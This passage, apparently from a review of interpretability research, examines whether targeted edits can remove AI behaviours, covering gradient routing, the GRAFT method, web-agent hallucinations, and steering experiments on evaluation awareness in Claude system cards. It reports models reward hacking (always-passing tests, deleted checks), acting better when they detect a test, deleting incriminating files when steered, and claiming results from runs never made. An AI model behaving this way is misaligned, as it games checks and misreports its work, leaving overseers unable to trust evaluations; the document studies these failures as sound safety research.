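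*Where Identity Lives* (2026) gives evidence for and against using localization to choose which layers to train. The study removed knowledge of particular people from models that process images and text. Training only the MLP layers with the largest causal effects removed much of that knowledge and preserved the models' other knowledge, while training random layers destroyed both. Attention layers also had a strong causal-tracing peak, but training them removed hardly anything, so a researcher who relied on tracing alone could have chosen the wrong part of the network.

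An edit that works on one model may also fail on another with a similar problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a set of directions while the model ran left no misaligned answers among 2,800 responses from one model. In a model from earlier research, 17.7% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 28.2% when the researchers removed random directions. The directions affected misalignment in both models, but the results support a claim of removal in only one.

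### How far a result generalizes

Joshi and colleagues argue that an interpretability claim generalizes only as far as its causal assumptions allow. An experiment can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions about everything it varied. They give the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

Suppose every dish in the test mazes is yellow, and the edited mouse ignores all of them. The edit may have removed dish-seeking, or it may have removed only the response to yellow dishes and left a separate detector that would still respond to red ones. Ten thousand more mazes with yellow dishes would not distinguish these explanations, but a few with red dishes might.

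To extend the result to new mazes, the researcher therefore has to assume that nothing in them lets the dish affect the mouse's movements by another route. Joshi and colleagues recommend the theory of transportability, which sets out when a causal effect found in one setting will hold in another. They hope it could predict where an edit will work before anyone makes it, but they leave this question to future research. For now, the theory is mainly useful because it requires researchers to state their assumptions, which others can then test.

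The opposing view is that a narrow claim can be useful without a full causal account. Joshi and colleagues attribute a general form of this view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who propose judging interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. Deeb and Roger similarly concede that safety may not require unlearning to remove information completely, and that making the information hard enough to reach could be sufficient. But they add that people tend to overestimate how hard the information is to reach.

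Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the system would pass the test and fail in use. This objection is strong when use differs from testing, but much weaker when the operator can keep the two the same. If the mouse's weights never change and it runs only in mazes from the test generator, 10,000 test mazes without dish-seeking bound its rate of dish-seeking at 0.03%, whatever the mechanism. An operator could rely on that figure without knowing whether the disposition is gone, but would have to repeat the tests after retraining the mouse or adding a new kind of maze.

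## Training an agent so that a behaviour can be removed

In both the CoinRun and maze agents, the search for units seems to have missed part of what supported the behaviour. A researcher who controls training can avoid this search by choosing beforehand which part of the network will learn the unwanted behaviour, then ablating that part. Gradient routing is one way to do this. It confines learning to chosen parts of the network, much as the LACUNA experiment did.

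### How gradient routing works

A network learns from its gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, a number that is higher the worse the network does. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the gradients by working backwards through the network from the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, modified this calculation so that different training examples change different parts of the network. If G(v) is the gradient at a part v, their rule is

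G(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v,

where u runs over the parts that receive v's output, and α(v, u) is a mask that the researcher chooses for each type of example. With every α equal to 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks that path, so the example can't change any weight that affects the loss only through it.

To make a behaviour removable, the researcher adds new units to the network, uses masks to route examples of the behaviour to those units throughout training, and deletes the units at the end. The masks don't alter the network's output, because every part still runs on every example.

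In an invented example, a mouse's attraction to a dish is r + f, where r and f are weights and the researcher will ablate only f. Training aims for an attraction of 1 and changes each weight in proportion to the gap, 1 − r − f. If both weights start at 0, ordinary training raises both to 0.5, so ablating f leaves half of the attraction. If the researcher instead labels every episode involving the dish and lets those episodes change only f, then r stays at 0, f rises to 1, and ablating f removes all of the attraction.

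Labels are rarely complete. Suppose the researcher labels half of the dish episodes and the unlabelled ones change both weights. Then f grows twice as fast as r, and ablation leaves a third of the attraction. But if the labelled episodes come first, f has already closed the gap when the unlabelled ones arrive, so r stays at 0. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the routed units handle a behaviour, related examples change the rest of the network little. Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing to discarding the labelled examples, because if they were discarded, the unlabelled ones would train the behaviour into the whole network. But absorption isn't guaranteed, as the first case shows.

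### A gridworld with a diamond and a ghost

Cloud and colleagues tested the method on an agent in a 5 × 5 gridworld, where they wanted it to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. An episode ended when the agent reached either one, or after 32 steps. The researchers could tell which one it had reached only if that square was under oversight, which happened with a fixed probability. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only on those.

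The policy network contained two smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that combined their outputs:

output = g · E_diamond + (1 − g) · E_ghost,

where g is between 0 and 1. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching either square. When an episode ended at a diamond under oversight, the diamond expert learned from it and the ghost expert did not, and the gate learned to favour the diamond expert. Episodes that ended at a ghost under oversight did the reverse, and unlabelled episodes updated everything. After 328 million steps of training, the researchers fixed g at 1, which ablated the ghost expert.

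A comparison agent without routing earned −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching anything else. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to go to nearby ghosts that weren't under oversight. The routed agent performed about as well with 5% oversight as the comparison agents did with six times as much, and it still did fairly well with 1%. Both routing and the gate were necessary. With the gate alone, the experts didn't specialize reliably. With routing alone, they specialized early in training but on average lost this specialization later.

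The ablated agent almost never headed for a ghost, but it would walk into one on the shortest path to the diamond. For this reason, its return was eventually about 0.2 lower than that of an agent trained on a sample of the episodes with full knowledge of where they ended. Ablation had removed the attraction to ghosts without teaching the agent to avoid them, so the agent would still be unsafe if ghosts were a hazard.

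Cloud and colleagues also expect a trade-off between removing a capability and removing a disposition. A capability such as finding a route may be impossible to separate from others the agent needs. A disposition may be easier to separate, but once it is gone, the remaining parts have to handle situations that the ablated part used to handle, and training may not have prepared them for this. Further training could restore competence but could also change the agent's dispositions again.

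### GRAFT

The gridworld agent was tiny, and the labels the researchers had were always correct. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to language models trained by reinforcement learning, using a monitor that systematically missed some of the unwanted behaviour. That behaviour was reward hacking, or earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Developers often subtract reward when a monitor detects a hack, but this can teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses.

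Their method, GRAFT, freezes a pretrained model and adds two equal-sized groups of new neurons, the RETAIN adapter and the FORGET adapter, to every layer. Together, the adapters increased the parameter count of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by about 0.7%. Training then repeats the following steps.

1. The model attempts a batch of tasks with both adapters switched on, and earns the usual reward.
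2. The monitor flags some of the attempts as hacks.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the FORGET adapter, with a gradient twice as large.
4. The model also practises in a separate "anchor" environment with only the RETAIN adapter switched on.

The doubling makes up for the update that the RETAIN adapter misses. Without the doubling, the model would learn detectable hacks more slowly than undetectable ones, so the monitor would act as a mild penalty. After training, the researchers ablate the FORGET adapter.

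Qwen3-8B learned to solve arithmetic puzzles such as making 98 from 44, 19 and 35. It had to return one program containing its answer and another that tested it, and it earned full reward if the answer passed the returned test. It could therefore cheat by returning a test that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears exactly once, or changing the puzzle. The monitor caught every test that always passes but none of the other hacks.

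| Training | Share of attempts with a hack |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Reward only | More than half, mostly always-passing tests |
| Reward penalty for flagged hacks | About 26%, by deleting the check |
| GRAFT, before ablation | Up to 38%, with always-passing tests |
| GRAFT, after ablation | 1.6% |
| Same adapters and ablation, no routing | About 22% |

The ablated model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the original model in a version where hacking was impossible. Ward and colleagues point out that developers who could see only the monitor's results might have chosen a model trained with the penalty, believing it never hacked.

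### Why the control without routing matters

The adapters contain everything the model learned during this training, so ablating one of them could reduce hacking even if the behaviour were spread equally across both. The fall from 38% to 1.6% doesn't, by itself, show that routing put the behaviour in the FORGET adapter.

The control had the same two adapters, the same anchor training and the same ablation, but every attempt updated both adapters. It still hacked in about 22% of attempts after ablation, and it solved puzzles about as well as the GRAFT model. Neither general damage nor the anchor training can explain the difference between 22% and 1.6%, so the difference is good evidence for the location claim. This control serves the same purpose as ablating random units in a finished network. Without it, a safety case could not justify the inference from "we ablated this part" to "the behaviour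 was in this part".

The near-zero rate for hacks that the monitor could not detect may not be a result of ablation. Those hacks never became common during GRAFT training, even with both adapters on. Ward and colleagues suggest that training put little pressure on the model to find them because it was already earning full reward from always-passing tests. If so, the model had not learned these hacks in the first place, and a later round of training without the FORGET adapter might still teach them.

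Tests in other programming environments give better evidence that the ablation removes more than the labelled hack. On problems from the website LeetCode, the model with both adapters hacked 39.6% of the time, usually by writing the expected answers into its program, which had not been possible in the puzzles. Ablating the FORGET adapter reduced this to 9.9%, close to the original model's 11.5%. But in four of five further variants, the model with both adapters hacked about as often as the original, so there was no added hacking to remove, and ablation lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

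### Smaller models and the anchor environment

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, in six simple environments. In one, the model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned extra reward for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flagged every word except "indeed". With a penalty for flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments, GRAFT produced less hacking than any other method tested, while the control without routing learned both detectable and undetectable hacks. Some of these models used undetectable hacks throughout training until the ablation, so they test removal more directly than the arithmetic puzzles do.

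The anchor environment mattered more here. The main training always runs with both adapters, so without the anchor the researchers never train the version they intend to deploy. When they left the anchor out, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six environments and below the original model's in another. Leaving it out made no significant difference in the arithmetic puzzles.

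For Qwen3-8B, the anchor was a set of LeetCode problems that offered no opportunity to hack. For the small models, Ward and colleagues could not find a suitable separate environment, so they used the same environment with a penalty for flagged answers. This gave the deployed version some direct training against the monitor, which GRAFT is supposed to avoid. In another experiment, the anchor consisted only of prompts that could not be hacked. Hacking was still absent after ablation, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor attempt. However, the anchor training may have caused the improvement on the intended task.

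Models trained with GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than models trained with a reward penalty. One likely reason is that honest attempts update both adapters, so ablation discards some of what the model learned from them. GRAFT also failed in a sorting task where the model came to cheat on every prompt. The model never practised sorting, and because GRAFT doesn't change the reward, the model had no incentive to start.

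### A larger model trained on recordings

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models doing programming tasks, without reinforcement learning. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of these. They tested the ablated model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt telling it to hack.

Without that prompt, the control without routing hacked in fewer than about 5% of tasks, so it looked nearly as good as GRAFT. With the prompt, the control hacked in about 80% of tasks and GRAFT in none. Because there were only 99 tasks, GRAFT's true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Sampling error on the tasks can't explain the difference between the two methods, but each had only one training run.

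GRAFT's hack rate of zero is also lower than expected from removal alone. When instructed to hack, the original model did so in about 30% of tasks, as did a model trained on recordings with every hack removed. GRAFT leaves the original weights frozen, so ablating the FORGET adapter can't delete an ability those weights already contained. The RETAIN adapter must therefore be suppressing it, perhaps because it learned to counteract the FORGET adapter during training, though the experiment did not test this. Ward and colleagues note that a model which ignores an instruction to hack may not be desirable.

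A related method trains the removable part first. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter on separate examples of an unwanted trait, froze it, kept it switched on while a second adapter learned the task, and then discarded the first. Because the frozen adapter already produced the trait, training pushed the task adapter less towards learning it. The method needs no labels on the task data. Across nine experiments, versions that preserved more of the desired behaviour generally suppressed the unwanted trait less and left more backdoors, meaning prompts that brought the trait back. GRAFT did better than a version of this method on the programming recordings.

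### How much leaks into the retained weights

Unlabelled examples can teach the unwanted behaviour to the part of the network that survives ablation. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured this leakage in a language model with 64 million parameters, trained on English and Spanish stories. They routed the labelled Spanish stories to a few dedicated units, ablated those units, and calculated

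leakage = (Spanish text that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish text in training).

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens (words or word fragments) but retained only as much as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

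Shilov and colleagues also found that Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the dedicated units than elsewhere, even with the masks off, as absorption predicts. Ward and colleagues looked for the same separation in their small environments and did not clearly find it. They had more success when each adapter had its own neurons than with LoRA, a common design in which both adapters adjust the same existing weights. Their explanation is that when two adapters can make the same change, training on an unlabelled example tends to make it in both, much as with r and f.

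Leakage may be much higher for subjects that have more in common than two languages do. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a language model removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. With labels on half of the data, the ablated model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. When the labelled examples were discarded instead, the figure was 85%. Some of the 60% must come from general language ability, which any useful model would have, but the figure is too high to say the subjects are gone.

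### Training for sparse, local modules

Routing requires labels for the behaviour. A different approach encourages the network to divide itself into modules, and then investigates what each one does. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, assigned every neuron in a policy network a position on a plane and added a penalty for long connections:

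penalty = λ Σ log((d − dₛ)|w| + 1),

where the sum runs over all connections, w is a connection's weight, d is its length, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and dₛ adjusts how much length matters compared with weight. The logarithm favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. If d − dₛ is 1, two weights of 1 cost 1.39 in total, while a single weight of 2 costs 1.10. During training, the algorithm also swapped the positions of important neurons whenever this lowered the penalty.

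Soligo and colleagues trained agents in three small gridworlds, where the agents had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or go to the correct one of two keys. The networks separated into modules, which a program identified from the connections and from correlations between the neurons' activations. To test a module, they set all its parameters to −50, which was meant to disable it, and ran 10,000 episodes. In a three-dimensional gridworld, disabling one module cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In the key task, disabling another cut up and down moves by 95%. In a less strongly penalized network for the same task, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%, so the division was less complete.

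Reversing the sign of every parameter in a module made the agent act wrongly along the module's axis instead of rarely moving along it. In the three-dimensional gridworld, this lowered the average return by 73%, compared with 36% for disabling a module. Even the value used for disabling, −50, is extreme enough that it could disrupt the rest of the network.

These modules handle directions of movement, so ablating one removes an ability and leaves the agent's goal in place. The closest thing to a goal in these networks is the information in the key task about which key to seek. No separate module formed for it, and it continued to feed both movement modules however strong the penalty was. By the time modules appeared, the penalty had also reduced the average return by about 12% in the two obstacle tasks and 0.8% in the key task.

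### What training adds to the four claims

Gradient routing best supports claims about where a behaviour is located, because the researcher knows where training was meant to put the labelled behaviour and can compare the result with a control trained without routing. It can also strengthen the evidence that the behaviour has been removed, but only if the tests can detect forms of it that the labels missed.

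Routing supplies part of the argument that a behaviour is absent, because labelled examples never updated the retained weights. It also partly answers Feakins and colleagues' objection to safety cases that test only the finished system. But the argument doesn't cover unlabelled examples, abilities already in a frozen model, or anything learned after the ablation. Retraining tests are still necessary. After Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a model, it took 350 steps to relearn it, as many as a model that had never trained on articles about biology or related subjects. Relearning took 50 steps after a conventional unlearning method.

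Routing makes a transfer claim somewhat simpler, because developers don't have to find matching units in the new system. They still have to repeat the training procedure, which requires control over training, and show that it works there. They can't apply routing to an existing agent, such as the CoinRun or maze agent, without training it further.

The labels must also cover enough of the behaviour for the removable part to learn what the behaviour's different forms have in common. In one of the small environments, a task about adding numbers, Ward and colleagues swapped the hacks the monitor could detect with those it could not, and the ablated model then hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap did little harm in two other environments, which they attribute to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the hacks. A developer using only that monitor might not know which case applied,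 so the final tests need another way to recognize the behaviour.

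## From small agents to large models

Ward and colleagues used GRAFT on language models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, so at least one way of making a behaviour removable also works outside gridworlds. But a safety team with a model that is already trained has to search for the relevant units, as researchers did in the CoinRun and maze agents. The transfer claim at issue is that such a search, and the edit based on it, will also work in a larger system.

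### How the systems differ

The CoinRun network has roughly 360,000 weights, and the layer the researchers edited has 32 channels, which form only 496 pairs. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 20,000 times as large and has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so testing every pair is impractical. The CoinRun network also has no connections that skip layers, but transformers depend on them. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total that every later layer takes as input, so information can bypass whichever layer a researcher edits.

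Units in a language model also tend to serve more purposes. The CoinRun agent plays one game with nine actions, while a language model writes code, translates and answers questions, using many of the same components for each. In Li and Subramani's experiments, ablating a task's own heads and MLP blocks damaged that task hardly more than ablating another task's did. An edit is therefore more likely to have side effects, and showing that it left other abilities intact would require testing far more abilities than anyone can.

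The CoinRun and maze agents had no memory, so they chose each action from the current image alone. A language-model agent also reads its instructions, the results of any tools it has used and a record of its earlier steps, which can act as a backup outside the network. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied an agent that operates live websites by choosing from a list of available actions. In about half of the steps where it chose a valid action, it had used the same page element before. When the researchers corrupted its internal representation of the list in those steps, the agent could still recover the element from its history. An ablation that removes information at one step may likewise fail if the agent wrote that information down at an earlier step.

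Researchers studying small agents can also check their claims against a simulator. The CoinRun program records which hazard ended a level and can make every buzzsaw invisible. On a live website, a researcher can automatically check whether the agent chose an action from the list, but nothing records which part of the page led to the choice. An agent's goals are even harder to determine. If a language-model agent deletes a file, no simulator can show whether it was tidying up or hiding evidence, so researchers have no ground truth for checking a claim that an edit removed a tendency to deceive.

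### Training diversity and interpretable features

One experiment gives some idea of whether features become easier or harder to find as training becomes broader. The researchers who edited the CoinRun agent trained more agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two for each number of levels. They extracted eight features from each agent's network. Two researchers, who didn't know how many levels each network had trained on, then independently judged whether each feature responded consistently to the same objects and whether its influence on the network's estimate of success made sense.

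The table averages the two networks, and for interpretability also the two researchers.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4% to 53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10% to 21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54% to 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75% to 90% |
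| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70% to 96% |

All of these agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. The agent trained on only 100 levels could succeed by memorizing them. Its estimate of success rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that it had learned how long each level took. The features behind the estimate focused on irrelevant background objects.

To explain this pattern, the researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, under which a network's features at a given level of abstraction, such as colours or objects, usually make sense to people if, and only if, its training varied enough at that level. The rationale for the "only if" part is that a network that can succeed by memorizing does not need general features. The researchers expected the "if" part to hold often but not always, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

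The hypothesis allows two opposite predictions for larger systems. One is that language models' features might be easier to interpret, and good ablation targets easier to find, because these models train on far more varied data than any CoinRun agent. "Understanding RL Vision" suggests that interpretation could become easier as models learn more complex tasks.

Treating each level of abstraction separately leads to the opposite prediction. CoinRun rearranges the same few objects, and the researchers found clear features only for objects. Lower-level features seemed to be memorized combinations of colours, and higher-level ones mixed several objects and were hard to decipher. Goals are also high-level, and training may hardly vary them. The maze agent learned to seek the corner because the cheese was always near it. If a lack of variety causes both goal misgeneralization and obscure features,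 then misgeneralized goals, which a safety team most wants to find, could be the hardest to locate, however varied the rest of the training data is.

The experiment can't show which of these predictions is right. The researchers called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". Raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels from how smooth the estimate of success looked, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could bias the result. They also disagreed a great deal; for one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. Performance on unseen levels improved by 11 percentage points between 100 and 1,000 training levels with no gain in interpretability, so performance and interpretability don't always rise together.

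An interpretable feature also does not guarantee a successful edit. The agent in the buzzsaw experiment trained on newly generated levels throughout, and its buzzsaw feature was easy to recognize, but removing that feature eliminated only about 39% of the response. Broader training could give a network more ways to detect the same thing, although Dai and colleagues found no sign of this when they varied colours and textures for their robot arms.

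### A web agent that invents page elements

Aghzal and colleagues' study is a more direct test of whether the search for units carries over. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model. At each step, it received a task, a summary of the web page and a list of available actions, and was told to choose only from that list. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. Aghzal and colleagues call such actions hallucinations. For example, when asked to find a particular car on a dealer's site, the agent tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked on "Shop".

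To find the components responsible for the invalid actions, the researchers disturbed one component at a time while the agent was producing valid ones. They multiplied the output of each MLP layer by ten and added random noise to each attention head. Most components had little effect. Some disturbances produced invalid actions, but these were usually garbled strings, whereas the agent's natural errors were plausible names, such as "Search", for elements that didn't exist. Someone who counted only invalid actions might have thought that the disturbance had reproduced the failure.

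Next, they changed several components at once, tripling the output of some attention heads and halving that of some MLP layers. They also trained linear probes to predict hallucinations, and steered the model by adding to its activations a vector based on a probe's weights. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each pair of rates to all the recorded actions.

| Intervention | Hallucinations fixed | Valid actions broken | Resulting share of hallucinations |
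|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 32.6% |
| Ten heads and three MLP layers with the largest individual effects | 4.4% | 3.5% | 33.5% |
| All heads in layer 22 and MLPs in layers 22 to 24 | 8.9% | 2.4% | 31.3% |
| The same, plus all heads in layer 27 | 5.9% | 27.6% | 49.3% |
| Steering with a probe from layer 17 | 85% | 7% | 9.6% |

Editing the components that looked most important individually would have made the agent slightly worse overall. The best component edit found in an extensive search would have helped only slightly. Steering was much more effective, but about half of the remaining hallucinations would be new ones it caused.

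Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the failure is spread across many components. This is plausible, but their experiments don't rule out that a small group is responsible. They ranked individual components by their effect on valid actions, and valid actions may depend on different components than hallucinations do. They also scaled and perturbed the components' outputs but didn't ablate them, and later units in a language model can cancel part of such a change.

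The success of steering doesn't locate the failure either. Like the maze agent's cheese vector, steering adds a signal to the activations and leaves every unit working. Its success also depended on the format of the agent's action list, which was originally in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list, the probe became less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. A removal claim based on the 85% figure would have to specify the list's format, which a developer could easily change without thinking of it as a change to the agent.

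The researchers also tried to trace the failure to part of the input. In cases where the agent had invented a "Search" element, they corrupted different parts of the prompt with noise and then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Corrupting the action list lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with about 0.67 when they corrupted the task description. Restoring the full state of the last layer recovered 0.36, but that state produces the next word, so restoring it practically restores the answer itself. Restoring only the output of an attention layer or an MLP recovered at most 0.08. The list matters, but the experiment doesn't show what in it makes the agent invent a search box.

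A simulator would make the next step easy, because a researcher could compare two pages that differed in one respect. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by deleting the action the agent had chosen and running the agent again. The agent hallucinated in only 38% of these cases. One step later, it chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and the two runs were often on quite different pages, so later steps were no longer comparable.

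The study did find that a probe on layer 18 could distinguish upcoming hallucinations from valid actions before the agent had produced a word. The probe scored 0.80, meaning it ranked a random hallucination above a random valid action 80% of the time. A monitor could use this signal to stop some bad actions even though nobody knows which components cause them.

The procedure from small agents found no small set of components whose adjustment fixed the behaviour, and the most effective intervention worked only in a narrow range of conditions. This gives a reason not to assume that the procedure will transfer to large agents. It doesn't show that localization fails in large agents generally, because the result covers only one model of modest size and one kind of failure.

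### Suppressing signs of a test

Developers already intervene on models' internal representations in safety assessments, but for a different purpose from the edits to small agents. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. If researchers suppress the internal signs of this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, and the model then behaves worse, its original test results were too favourable.

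Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes such an experiment. The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". The researchers then steered the model in the opposite direction to each vector, at every word or word fragment, rather than ablating the vector.

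The researchers tested the model on 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct while nobody was logging its actions. Without steering, the model said it might be in a test in more than 80% of the scenarios and never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made it mention tests less often. For some vectors, misaligned actions also rose, usually to between 1% and 5% and at most to 8% or 9%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random autoencoder features, using vectors of the same length as those for the other autoencoder features. This produced no misaligned actions, so the increase is unlikely to be due to general disturbance of the model.

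Anthropic concluded that the model's tendency to avoid misaligned behaviour is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". It also noted that the rate of misaligned behaviour never exceeded that of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which was about 11% without steering. But the most effective suppression raised the new model's rate to 9%, removing most of its measured advantage on this test. With only 100 scenarios, the remaining difference is well within sampling error.

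Other tests gave different results. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Suppression had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, and some vectors pushed its rate above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic inferred that training had also improved the model in ways unrelated to evaluation awareness. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the company judged overall that awareness explained part, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models. It could not rule out that the low rates of deception in its tests were partly due to awareness.

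The increase in misaligned actions might also have another cause. Anthropic could not rule out that some vectors combined evaluation awareness with something related to ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing them would weaken both. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the visible reasoning that usually comes before such an act. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model carry out whatever actions were available without considering their ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning. The random controls also matched the strength of only the autoencoder features, because Anthropic didn't standardize the lengths of the four vectors made from pairs of prompts.

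A result in which suppression has no effect is even harder to interpret. The model may behave well whether or not it detects a test, or it may still detect the test by other means. There is no equivalent of CoinRun's invisible buzzsaws, because nobody can produce a test that is certain to contain no sign of being one. A fall in how often the model mentions tests is a poor substitute, since the model may still represent the test internally without mentioning it.

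Researchers can avoid part of this problem by deliberately training the behaviour into a model. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a language model to write Python type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a variable holds, more often in tests than in deployment. Steering then made the model behave in tests as it did in deployment. They had computed the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so they had not fitted it to the behaviour they wanted to reveal. This is good evidence that the method can work, although a habit of adding type hints may be much simpler than a tendency to deceive.

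The effect of steering also varies between models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that changing open-weight reasoning models' representation of being tested significantly affected their safety-related behaviour, but not in the same way in each model. Developers therefore have to repeat the experiment for each model.

### Later system cards

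Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2026 on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in simulated conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour. It suppressed three vectors, one each for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. The controls were vectors from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour overall, mainly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. It had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The steered model still scored lower on misalignment than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

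The vectors were a tenth the typical size of the model's activations, roughly the largest the researchers could use before outputs became abnormal. Because of this limit, the experiment, like the repeated buzzsaw edits, doesn't show how the system would behave if the signal were completely gone. The researchers also tested an early version of the model, so applying the result to the released version requires a further small assumption that the two respond similarly.

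Anthropic also used tools that put internal activations into words to estimate how often evaluation awareness occurs. It found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in the simulated conversations, and the model didn't mention it in most of those turns. In ordinary internal use, it found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns. This gap suggests the model can often distinguish tests from real work. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that tests and real work appear largely distinguishable in the model's internal representations, but that this distinction has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

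Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on reading internal activations, and its section on them describes no suppression experiment. An AI investigator used a tool that translates activations into sentences to examine transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. In one transcript, the model wrote that its new game strategy had won "in my runs" although it had run nothing, and the translated activations described the claim as invented. Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in these analyses. But like a probe, this method can't show that what it decodes caused the behaviour. Most of the transcripts and all of the activations came from an early version of the model.

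The same system card raises Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The reason was recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not an interpretability result. A reassuring internal analysis therefore did not outweigh evidence from behaviour.

For the next model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic presented its argument about misalignment risk as a list of changes to the previous one. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the risk remains low, but worries that this format makes it easy to dismiss each small change and keep an argument that is no longer credible. The same could happen with an ablation result if a safety case cites an experiment on an early version of one model and later cases report only changes. Nobody may notice that the experiment no longer describes the system in use.

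These interventions test whether behavioural results are reliable. The strongest conclusion so far is that evaluation awareness accounts for some of the good behaviour in some tests. None of the interventions supports a claim that Anthropic removed a disposition.

### Interpretability as a route to assurance

Researchers disagree about how much assurance such methods could eventually provide. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the optimistic case in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hopes for the equivalent of a brain scan that would be highly likely to reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. Developers could scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

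In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues that interpretability methods give an incomplete and error-prone picture of a network, so failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. He doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable enough on their own either, and recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

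Amodei and Nanda agree that interpretability is useful when it finds something. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment supports this, because it gave Anthropic a reason to trust its behavioural tests less. They disagree about what to conclude when a search finds nothing, and any claim that a model lacks something depends on that conclusion. The web-agent study is a small example in Nanda's favour. When Aghzal and colleagues searched the model with a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text, the features that best separated hallucinations from valid actions had no clear connection to the failure. Yet a simple probe could predict the failure in advance, so the model did contain the information. A team with only the autoencoder might have concluded that there was no warning sign. However, Amodei's argument is about future tools, and an autoencoder trained on recordings of agents might have done better.

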